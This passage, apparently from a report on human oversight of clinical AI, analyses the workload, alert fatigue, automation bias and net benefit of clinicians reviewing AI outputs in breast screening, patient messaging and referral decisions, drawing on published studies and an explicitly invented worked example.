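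The remaining work may also fall on scarcer staff. Some British services let radiographers do initial reads but not arbitrations, so the AI could save radiographers' time while giving senior readers more to do. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings and warn that replacing the second reader "may simply shift effort to arbitration". In studies where the AI instead decided which mammograms needed a human reader, or how many readers each needed, initial reads fell by 44 to 70 per cent.

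All these savings are relative to using two human readers. People would still spend roughly 1,200 hours reading and arbitrating the mammograms that Google's AI could process, and compared with using AI alone, all of that time is extra work created by the human check.

### Extra reviews in Scotland

AI can also create reviews that nobody would otherwise have done. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report GEMINI, an evaluation of AI in the screening of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks on it. A member of the research team timed these reviews with a stopwatch.

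| Time for the extra review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |

The readers did 122 extra reviews in total and recalled five women for each additional cancer. If each review took the midpoint of its time band, the reviews took about 12 hours, or 64 minutes per additional cancer, though the bands allow anything from 30 to 99 minutes per cancer. Two or three readers took part in each review, so this amounts to roughly two to three hours of staff time per cancer if all of them were present throughout.

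The study does not report a monetary cost. At an assumed 100 pounds an hour, the readers' time would cost about 200 to 300 pounds per additional cancer found. The five women recalled for each cancer also need clinic appointments, further imaging and sometimes biopsies, which would probably cost more than the extra reading.

Finding the last cancer also took more reviews than the average per cancer. De Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter AI setting that would have led to 896 extra reviews, 45 recalls and 10 cancers detected. The more sensitive setting therefore required 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls to find one more cancer. If those reviews took the average time, finding the eleventh cancer took about 8 to 12 hours of staff time. A service might still choose to spend that time, but it should base the decision on this figure rather than on the average.

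An extra review adds reading time even if it takes no longer than an ordinary read. De Vries and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the extra reviews were this short, but that doesn't support their conclusion that using AI this way does not increase overall reading time. By their count, the reviews raised the number of human reads by 6 per cent if one person did each review, which would mean about 12 per cent with two people and 18 per cent with three.

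They also modelled a combined workflow that keeps the extra reviews but drops the second human reader when the AI and the first reader both clear a woman. This would save 31 per cent of reads with one person doing each extra review, 25 per cent with two and 19 per cent with three. The 31 per cent figure appears in the paper's summary, but the senior readers in the actual evaluation worked in twos and threes. Counting reads also treats an arbitration as equal to an ordinary read, although at this centre it takes about twice as long. (A ratio of two would raise the saving in Kelly and colleagues' study to 40 per cent.)

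The extra reviews look like a much smaller burden when compared with acting on the AI's opinion unchecked. AI alone would have recalled all 1,345 women, and the senior readers dismissed 1,290 of those recalls, each taking one or two minutes of staff time. Some of the dismissals may prove to be mistakes, because the three-year follow-up that would reveal missed cancers was not yet available. In more than half of the dismissed cases, the readers saw that an earlier mammogram looked much the same. The AI does not use earlier mammograms, so a version that did could spare readers many of these reviews.

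### AI-drafted replies to patients

Patients send their doctors many messages through hospital websites, and some hospitals now use AI to draft the replies. The clinician reads the patient's message and the draft, then edits the draft or writes a new reply. The draft adds to the clinician's reading, although hospitals hoped it would save time.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied an early version at the University of California San Diego in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and followed 70 colleagues who never got them. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts raised reading time by 21.8 per cent and made replies 17.9 per cent longer. Writing time fell by 5.9 per cent, a change that chance could explain. Doctors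 typically spent about 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing before the drafts arrived, so these changes amount to about six seconds more reading and four seconds less writing.

Some of the increase in reading time may reflect how volunteers behaved during the study rather than the drafts. Among doctors still waiting for the drafts, the median reading time also rose, from 25 to 29 seconds. In those three weeks, the only period when one randomised group had drafts and the other did not, the medians were 31 seconds with drafts and 29 without. The published estimate also uses data from the 70 doctors who had not volunteered, whose reading time hardly changed.

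Clinicians at Stanford felt less burdened in the same summer, although they saved no time. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, compared 162 clinicians in the five weeks before and after the drafts became available. The average time from opening a message to sending a reply was about 260 seconds before and 268 seconds after, and neither reading nor writing time changed significantly. But the clinicians' average task load score fell from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their work exhaustion scores also fell, and 12 of their 13 comments about time were favourable.

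Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. That is plausible, but clinicians started from the draft for only about one reply in five, which seems too few to reduce their load by almost a quarter. The study had no comparison group, only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and people often rate a new tool generously. Something other than the drafts probably contributed to the improvement.

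Later studies have mostly observed clinicians using AI in their ordinary work. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, from a hospital where staff do not work in English, clinicians used the draft as a template for 58 per cent of replies. They wrote faster when they kept much of the draft, but took longer between reading the message and acting on it, so the total time was about the same. The drafts may not have caused the faster writing, since clinicians are more likely to keep a draft when the question is easy.

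A New York health system provides the clearest example of time saved on some messages and lost on others. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, drafts cut response time by about 20 seconds per message. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which covers 75 staff, reports that the AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. That makes four unneeded drafts for each reply sent, so spending five seconds on each unneeded draft would cancel the 20-second saving. If drafts saved time only when staff used them, which was about a fifth of the time, the average saving would be four seconds per reply, and one second on each unneeded draft would cancel it. The health system could avoid this loss by generating drafts only when clinicians request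 them.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages rather than live ones. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Some newer studies estimate editing effort without timing anyone. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) does this by comparing AI drafts with clinicians' own replies. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), which covered 51 messages, clinicians judged that drafts from two models managed by their own institution would need less editing than those from the records company Epic. Such estimates can help a hospital choose between systems, but they leave out the time a clinician spends deciding that a draft needs no changes.

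These studies compare replying from an AI draft with writing a reply unaided. When the alternative is sending the AI's reply automatically, all the reading and editing is extra work, as it was for AMIE's supervisors.

### Logs, observation and questionnaires

The time figures in these message studies come from the record system's logs, which store the time of each click. Logs cover thousands of messages with little effort and don't disturb anyone, but researchers have to decide which clicks mark the start and end of a task. In both the San Diego and Stanford studies, reading time ran from when the clinician last opened the message to when she clicked to reply, and writing time ran from that click until she sent the reply. The time a doctor spends thinking about her answer therefore counts as reading if she thinks before clicking and as writing if she thinks afterward, so it is safer to compare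 the sum of the two times.

Interruptions can make the logged reading time too short or too long. If a doctor reads a draft, closes it to see a patient and reopens it an hour later, the log omits her first reading. As with the logs of delay, time away from an open message counts as reading. Garcia and colleagues discarded any time above 50 minutes, but a 40-minute absence would have stayed in their data.

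A few very long times like this raise the mean but hardly affect the median. This may partly explain why the mean reading time was 113 seconds at Stanford while the median in San Diego was about 26 seconds. Studies that measure only the time spent on replies also miss the time clinicians spend reading drafts that they then ignore.

An observer with a stopwatch can tell whether a reviewer is reading or away. She can also record telephone calls, conversations with colleagues and the number of people in the room. A study could use these records to replace Kelly and colleagues' assumption about arbitration with a measurement. But observation is expensive, so it usually covers few people for a short time, and people may work faster or more carefully when someone is watching. The observer also cannot see how hard the reviewer is concentrating.

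Researchers usually measure that effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire first developed for aviation. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Garcia and colleagues used a four-question version adapted for doctors. The questionnaire can detect changes that timing a task would miss, such as the task becoming less tiring without becoming shorter, but researchers can't convert those changes into hours that a hospital could use for other patients. The answers also depend on memory and mood, and a survey about several weeks of work with electronic records can't separate the effort of checking AI from the effort of the clinician's other work.

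A hospital could combine the three methods by logging every review, observing a small random sample to see how inaccurate the logs are, and asking the reviewers in that sample to rate the task as soon as they finish. It would also need to know how often those reviewers corrected the AI's errors and how often they introduced new ones on the same cases, because a reviewer who approves every output after a glance will have short review times and may well report a light workload.

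## Alert fatigue and declining attention

Reviewers can get into the habit of approving after a glance just from doing the work. Hospitals have seen the same kind of fatigue most often with drug alerts. A doctor who has had 50 allergy warnings about drugs her patients have taken safely for years may click past the fifty-first before she notices that this patient once nearly died from the drug.

If a doctor overrides all 51 warnings without reading them, the computer log will show an override rate of 100 per cent. A colleague who reads each one, dismisses 50 for good reason and heeds the last will have a rate of 98 per cent. A high override rate therefore does not prove fatigue or harm. To tell these doctors apart, a researcher has to find out which alerts were right, then compare how often each doctor overrode the right ones and the wrong ones.

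### Override rates and appropriateness

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found average override rates of 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. The 46.2 per cent figure comes from a study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital. It is doubtful, because that study's summary reports that clinicians overrode 73.3 per cent of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts.

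In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors also read the patients' records and judged the overrides by rules they had agreed beforehand. For example, an override might count as appropriate if the patient had already tolerated the drug. The table gives the percentage of overrides they judged appropriate in three of the studies.

| Type of alert | General inpatients | Outpatients | Intensive care |
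|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 97 | 92 | 83 |
| Duplicate drug | 98 | 82 | not studied |
| Drug interaction | 62 | 12 | 82 |
| Patient's age | 26 | 39 | 14 |
| Kidney function | 2 | 12 | 88 |

The kidney alerts show that override rates can be very misleading. Intensive-care staff overrode 97 per cent of them, usually rightly. About half of the overridden alerts concerned potassium, magnesium and similar salts, which intensive-care units routinely give and monitor. The outpatient clinicians overrode only 78 per cent of their kidney alerts, but reviewers approved of one in eight of those overrides.

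The intensive-care hospital had recently replaced its own record system with a commercial one. Staff had refined the old system's alerts over the years. After the switch, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode some types more often. Fatigue could explain the increase in overrides, but so could the poorer quality of the new alerts, and the change in the override rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

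Reviewers within each study agreed closely. Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, far higher than the agreement among the annotators who rated AI errors in the correction experiment described earlier. But a high kappa shows only that two people applied the same rules in the same way. In two intensive-care studies from 2016, reviewers judged drug-interaction overrides appropriate in 0 per cent of cases in one and 82 per cent in the other. This gap probably has more to do with the choice of alerts and rules than with the doctors.

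The results also depend on which overrides are reviewed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug-interaction overrides in primary care, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers considered 68 per cent of them appropriate, so even these clinicians usually had a defensible reason. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so that proportion would be too low for alerts in general.

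The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are an unreliable guide to why they did so. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and a doctor can click it without reading the alert or intending to monitor anything. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides of AI advice by cause: the clinician knows something that the record omits, disagrees with the advice, lacks time, has to follow a local protocol or lacks the skill to carry out the advice. These categories are a useful start, but the researchers haven't yet validated them, and none covers a clinician who never read the advice.

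Over a year, clinicians at one hospital overrode all of its kidney alerts, about 42,000 in total. Reviewers checked two samples of these alerts, which allows a comparison between right and wrong alerts. In a random sample of 300 that advised changing a dose, they found that 12.5 per cent of the alerts were valid and 90.5 per cent of the overrides were appropriate. In a second sample of 300, which advised avoiding a drug, 29.6 per cent of the alerts were valid and 76.5 per cent of the overrides were appropriate.

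Most of those overrides were appropriate. But if all the inappropriate ones involved valid alerts, clinicians wrongly dismissed about three quarters of the valid alerts in both samples (9.5 of every 12.5, and 23.5 of every 29.6). They responded to valid and invalid alerts in the same way, as people who had stopped reading them would. The same pattern could appear if the alert window gave clinicians no practical way to accept the advice, so the hospital would still need to watch people using it.

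### Harm after an override

Few studies have followed patients to see whether an override hurt them. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did so in six intensive-care units in 2016 and 2017. They selected 2,448 overrides by alert type, a number equal to about a tenth of the alerts shown. Two pharmacists independently judged each override. They agreed on 92 per cent (a kappa of 0.89) and considered 81.6 per cent appropriate.

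Patients received the drug after 1,636 of these overrides. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts found 56 injuries that the drug might have caused. There were 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

This evidence of harm is weaker than it looks. Only four of the 56 injuries were definitely due to the drug. The published rates together imply that only about 13 injuries followed inappropriate overrides. About 43 followed overrides that the pharmacists approved of, and a doctor can be right to accept a risk even if it ends up harming the patient.

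Most of the alerts warned that two drugs together might lengthen the QT interval, a measurement from the heart tracing. A long interval can precede a dangerous heart rhythm, and the study counted an interval above 500 milliseconds as an injury even without symptoms. But the pharmacists considered the patient's earlier QT interval when they judged whether an override was appropriate. A patient who started close to 500 was therefore more likely both to have an "inappropriate" override and to cross the limit, so the two would be correlated even if the override had no effect.

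The study also does not show what would have happened if the doctors had followed the alerts. Haloperidol, a drug that calms severely agitated patients, set off the most interaction alerts, and withholding it has its own risks.

An earlier retrospective study at the same hospital reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven injuries, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). Injuries were more likely after a mistaken override. The true number of injuries may be higher, since staff don't always record a drug's side effects.

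Another way to estimate the harm is to have someone else review each override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe, of which prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of cases, and prescribers accepted about four fifths of those recommendations. The reviews therefore changed treatment in only roughly 25 of every 1,000 reviewed overrides. To find those cases, the pharmacists also had to read the other 975, which could cause fatigue in them too.

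### Repeated reminders and workload

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much to do and too many uninformative messages to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which they gradually stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often. The data came from the records of 112 primary-care clinicians from 2010 to 2013 and covered both drug alerts and reminders about routine care.

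Each additional reminder in a visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30 per cent, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats lowered it by 10 per cent. Repeats for the same patient within a year made up about a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders. Clinicians did not accept fewer alerts when they had more patients or more visits. Nor did their response to a newly introduced reminder start high and then decline, as would be expected if desensitisation were the cause.

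These results suggest that a hospital should remove repeated reminders before it addresses how many patients each clinician sees. But they don't prove that repetition causes fatigue. A reminder usually repeats because nobody acted on it the first time, perhaps for a good reason. If a patient refused a vaccine in March, her doctor may ignore the same reminder in June after careful thought. Patients with many reminders also tend to have many illnesses, which leaves less time for each reminder.

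Timing can have the same effect as repetition. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. Some said useless alerts no longer tired them because they had stopped relying on them. These staff would report little fatigue on a questionnaire, even though they might miss a valid warning.

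Staff respond similarly to alarms from wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies and mainly positive effects in 14. Some nurses ignored alarms that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and some staff deliberately switched alarms off.

### The kidney-injury trials

All of this evidence is observational, and only a trial can show whether an alert helps or harms patients overall. In 2021, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues at Yale published a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. They randomly assigned 6,030 inpatients with the condition at six hospitals to an alert or usual care. When a clinician opened the record of a patient in the alert group, a window appeared with a notice of the injury and a set of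 relevant orders.

Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of patients in the alert group and 20.9 per cent in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The alert made no measurable difference overall. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 per cent in the usual-care group. These hospitals had 765 patients in total, so if the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 60 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the usual-care group.

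Alert fatigue alone is a poor explanation for those deaths. If clinicians had ignored the alert, their patients would have fared about as well as without it. To cause deaths, the alert would have had to lead clinicians to act harmfully or distract them from something more important. It did increase some kidney-related care, but the researchers found no sign that these changes accounted for the worse outcomes.

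Non-teaching hospitals have fewer junior doctors to read an alert and decide what it means for the patient, so a busy senior doctor might have followed it too readily, though this is a guess. The difference could also be due to chance. Chance would rarely produce such a difference in a single comparison, but the trial compared several outcomes across six hospitals, which made one more likely. With only two non-teaching hospitals, the researchers also couldn't tell whether the difference was due to teaching status or to some other feature the two shared. The result is a good reason to monitor deaths when a hospital introduces an alert, but it isn't enough evidence to conclude that such alerts cause deaths.

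Later trials at Yale tested alerts with more specific advice. In one, published in 2023, the alert appeared only for patients with kidney injury who were taking certain drugs that might worsen it. Among 5,060 patients, clinicians stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1 per cent of the alert group and 55.9 per cent of the others. In the alert group, 23.1 per cent of patients died, received dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 25.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

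Another trial, published in 2024 by Aklilu and colleagues, replaced the standard message with individual recommendations from a doctor and a pharmacist for each of about 4,000 patients. Clinicians carried out more of the recommended steps than under usual care, but the results were no better: 19.8 per cent of patients had a bad outcome with the recommendations and 18.4 per cent without. So irrelevant alerts can't be the whole reason the original trial found no benefit. Good advice may do little for a patient whose kidneys are already failing, even when clinicians follow it.

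### Doctors who accept wrong AI advice

A doctor's approval of an AI's output is even less useful than an override for judging how carefully she has read. Researchers have therefore knowingly given doctors incorrect AI output to see how many notice the errors.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, 20 primary-care doctors handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors that could have harmed the patient. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. On average, they missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four.

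The doctors seem to have trusted fluent drafts from the start, which is automation bias rather than fatigue. More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, so a lack of errors can't have made the doctors careless, and eighteen messages are too few to wear anyone out. Compared with sending every draft automatically, their review still removed about a third of the errors. The study doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

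Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others.

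Because only half of the cases had faulty advice, the loss on those cases was probably about 23 percentage points, or twice the average difference. The trial had no untrained doctors and no trained doctors working without AI, so it cannot show how much the training helped. It also doesn't show that review made matters worse, because the doctors would presumably have scored lower if they had followed every faulty recommendation.

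*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers who trust an AI too much at first learn from its mistakes. It reports two experiments, one with 105 doctors and the other with 118. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The doctor chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

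The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards the doctors rated how well the drug had worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Drug worked equally for both groups | Drug did not work |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients who received it | 89 per cent | 78 per cent |
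| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 56 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors saw only part of the evidence because of their own treatment choices. In the first experiment, a typical doctor gave the drug to 27 patients with the "high" label, of whom about 19 recovered, and to 17 with the "low" label, of whom about 12 recovered. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but a doctor who remembered the number of recoveries and not the rate would think the drug worked better in the "high" group. The typical doctor also left only three "high" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fared without the drug.

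Even a doctor who counted the results perfectly could not have been sure that the labels were wrong. With so few patients, a true difference of 20 percentage points between the groups could easily have produced the results she saw. It was therefore reasonable for the doctors to keep some trust in the AI, especially as nobody had told them whether it had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that this deference may make sense when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease.

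The ratings for the useless drug are harder to defend. Doctors rated it about 20 points lower in the "low sensitivity" group, although treated patients recovered just as often there. Some doctors may have misread the scale and reported how many treated patients recovered, which would give an answer near 70, but that would not explain the difference between groups. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI reliable were no more influenced by its labels than those who doubted it, so asking doctors how much they trusted the AI would not have identified who needed help.

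A simple warning helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which participants sorted pictures of tissue into healthy and diseased with advice from an AI that made systematic mistakes. University students who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its bad advice less often than those who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about errors also worked. But in the last experiment, even people who had been warned made more errors with AI advice than people who sorted the pictures alone. The task was easy enough to do without help, so a real clinical AI might still be useful.

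### From alerts to AI review

In studies of both alerts and AI review, reviewers deal with many outputs, few cases need action, and the same messages recur. If an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a reviewer sees about 49 correct outputs for each error, and approving everything unread would be right 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, a doctor who gets mostly useless alerts learns to dismiss them.

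The effect of repeated alerts probably carries over most directly to AI-assisted screening. In the Scottish breast-screening evaluation, more than half of the AI flags that readers dismissed were for something that looked much the same on an earlier mammogram. If the AI marks the same harmless spot at every screening, Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that readers will take such marks less seriously. Hiding a mark that readers have already dismissed would reduce the repetition, but it could also hide a cancer that has since begun to grow there.

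Doctors dismiss most drug alerts because most are unhelpful, so override rates for these alerts do not indicate how often doctors will reject the output of an AI that is usually right. Alerts also interrupt other work, whereas reading the AI's output is the reviewer's task, so she may concentrate better, at least for the first hour.

Fatigue can also reduce the harm a reviewer does, because a reviewer who approves everything introduces no errors, though she corrects none either. The invented reviewer from earlier raised the number of errors from 20 to about 30 per 1,000 patients when the AI was wrong in 2 per cent of cases. If she stopped reading and approved everything, the number would return to 20 and her patients would be safer. But the hospital would be paying for a check that does nothing, while its staff and patients believed that someone was reviewing the AI's work.

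### Seeded test errors

A hospital can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting wrong outputs in their work and counting how many they correct. Correction rates are otherwise hard to measure in routine care, because nobody knows at the time which of the AI's outputs are wrong. Airport security runs a similar test, using software to add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

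The simplest safe way to test reviewers with wrong AI outputs is to use old cases. The hospital takes a past case with a certain diagnosis, attaches a wrong AI output and places it in the reviewer's list as if it were new. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software marks the case as a test and sends nothing to a ward or a patient. Altering the output for a current patient would be riskier, because it would delay that patient's care and a software fault could release the wrong answer.

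Planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, and past errors by the same system are the best source. A reviewer who notices that a report describes the wrong leg may still miss a faint tumour that the AI also missed. The hospital should also plant some correct outputs on difficult cases, because a reviewer who has become suspicious of everything will catch more errors but also change more correct outputs to wrong ones.

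Tests that use planted errors must stay rare, or they will change the behaviour they measure. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the hospital plants one error for every 100 real outputs, the reviewer sees errors in about 3 per cent of cases. The extra errors may make her more alert. If so, patients benefit, but the measured rate no longer applies to a hospital without tests.

When planted errors are rare, it takes a long time to measure changes in how often reviewers correct them. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 60 per cent in quiet periods to 40 per cent in busy ones, a hospital needs about 100 planted errors in each kind of period. At one planted error per 100 outputs, that means about 20,000 reviews. Most hospitals would have to combine the results of many reviewers, which also makes the tests less likely to be used to punish individuals.

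For every review, the hospital should record how many cases the reviewer had already read in that session, the time since her last break and how many cases were waiting. The software should choose at random when each planted error appears, so that the errors in busy periods are no harder to catch than those in quiet ones. Even then, busy periods may fall at night or when staff are short, so reviewers might catch fewer errors because they are tired or lack help, not because they have more cases. Randomly varying the length of reviewing sessions would give a clearer answer.

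Without such tests, a hospital might track the override rate, but that rate can fall for opposite reasons. When the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the same invented reviewer overrides 6.8 per cent of all outputs. Suppose that a year later her override rate has fallen to 3 per cent. The table gives two possible explanations.

| | AI has improved | Reviewer has tired |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
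| Correction rate | 50 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Introduced-error rate | 2 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Override rate | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Errors left per 1,000 patients | about 30 | about 90 |

Her override rate is the same in both columns, but three times as many patients get a wrong decision if she has tired. The hospital could find out whether she has tired by planting errors, because she would catch about half of them if she hasn't and a fifth if she has.

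## Weighing the benefits and harms of a check

Once a hospital knows how often a reviewer corrects the AI and how often she makes its correct outputs wrong, it still has to set those results against the delay, tests and working hours that her reviews add. The calculation has five terms:

net benefit = harm prevented by corrections − harm from introduced errors − harm from delay − harm from added tests − care displaced by staff time

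The comparison is with AI alone, so a positive result means that patients do better with the check.

A hospital can add these terms together only if it measures them all in the same unit. As in the chest-pain example, counting errors isn't enough, so the hospital has to weight each kind of error by its severity. If a needless referral counts as 1 point of harm and a missed disease as 20, the hospital would accept up to 20 needless referrals to find one more case. Patients should help choose the weights, since they bear both harms, and the weights should be set before anyone sees the results, which makes it harder to pick them to get a desired answer.

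Staff time also needs a value in points. A reviewer's salary is what her time costs the hospital, but patients lose the care she would otherwise have given. That loss may be large if she is taken away from a crowded emergency department. If she was hired only to review, patients instead lose whatever else the hospital could have bought with her salary.

### A hypothetical service of 10,000 decisions

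The figures in this example are invented. An AI decides which of 10,000 patients a clinic should refer to a specialist, and 600 of them have the disease in question. The AI misses 100 of the 600 and refers 400 healthy people, so it is wrong for 5 per cent of the patients.

A reviewer then reads every output. She finds 30 of the 100 missed cases and cancels 200 of the 400 needless referrals. She also dismisses 10 of the 500 correct referrals and refers 90 of the 9,000 healthy people whom the AI had cleared. The number of errors falls from 500 to 370. The hospital values the effects as follows:

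- A missed disease counts as 20 points and a needless referral as 1, including any tests that follow from it.
- The check delays each referral by two days, and each day costs a patient with the disease 0.05 points. At that rate a year's delay costs about 18 points, which is consistent with the 20 for a missed disease if the clinic would find it at the next yearly visit.
- The reviewer orders 200 extra blood tests that do not change her decisions, at 0.2 points each.
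- Each review takes two minutes, or 333 hours in total. In an hour of her ordinary clinic, she would have prevented half a point of harm to other patients.

The first column of the table gives the result, and each of the other columns changes one assumption.

| Points of harm | Starting case | AI errors halved | Missed disease counts as 4 | Six minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by corrections | +800 | +400 | +320 | +800 |
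| Introduced errors | −290 | −312 | −130 | −290 |
| Delay | −49 | −54 | −10 | −49 |
| Added tests | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Staff time | −167 | −167 | −167 | −500 |
| Net benefit | +254 | −173 | −27 | −79 |

In the starting case, the check does about as much good as finding 13 more cases of the disease. Each of the three changes reverses that conclusion.

When the AI makes half as many errors, the reviewer still corrects slightly more errors than she introduces (115 against 103). A hospital that only counted errors would keep the check, although it now does more harm than good once severity, delay, tests and time are included. The check breaks even at an AI error rate of about 2.2 per cent if only errors are counted, and at 3.5 per cent if those other factors are included.

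The reviewer finds 30 missed cases and dismisses only 10 correct referrals, so her check does more good when a missed disease is more severe. If a missed disease counts for less than about 5.5 points, the harm she prevents no longer outweighs the check's other drawbacks. The harm from delay falls in proportion, since waiting for treatment of a mild disease does less harm. When reviewers lose more disease than they find, giving missed disease a greater weight makes the result worse. In the London breast-screening study, human involvement spared about 21 healthy women a recall for each recall of a woman with cancer that it lost. That check did net harm if losing one such recall is worse than 21 needless recalls. However, many of the lost recalls might not have led to a diagnosis, so the true threshold is probably higher than 21.

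If an hour of the reviewer's clinic time prevents 0.5 points of harm, the check stops being worthwhile when a review takes more than about five minutes. If that hour prevented 1.3 points, even a two-minute review would not be worthwhile.

The result of +254 is also less exact than it looks. It depends partly on the 10 correct referrals that the reviewer dismissed, and because that count is small, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18. That uncertainty alone puts the net benefit between about 90 and 360 points. A hospital should repeat the calculation with the high and low values of each input to see whether the result changes sign.

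### Reviewing only some cases

The clinic could ask the reviewer to read only the software's least certain outputs instead of every output. Suppose the least certain fifth contains 60 of the 100 missed cases and 280 of the 400 needless referrals, and she performs as well as before. The clinic could also audit a random 5 per cent of cases after acting on them, in time to reverse any mistakes, or have no routine review.

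| Policy | Reviews | Net benefit, starting case | Net benefit, AI errors halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 10,000 | +254 | −173 |
| Review the least certain fifth | 2,000 | +393 | +127 |
| Random audit of 5 per cent | 500 | +15 | −6 |
| No routine review | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selective review does best in both columns because it prevents most of the harm that full review does in a fifth of the time, and the reviewer has fewer chances to change a correct output to a wrong one. This depends on how well the confidence score identifies wrong outputs. If the score were unrelated to which outputs were wrong, the chosen fifth would contain only a fifth of the errors, and the net benefit would drop from 393 to about 51. If the AI's errors were also halved, the net benefit would be about −35, and the clinic would do better with no routine review.

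Even a good confidence score leaves some errors in the outputs that nobody reviews. In the example, 40 of the missed cases are among the 8,000 outputs that go out unread because their confidence scores were high. A reviewer who read those outputs too would find 12 of the 40, but she would also dismiss 8 correct referrals. High-confidence mistakes are especially likely when a case differs from those the developers used to set the score, for example because the clinic has bought a new camera.

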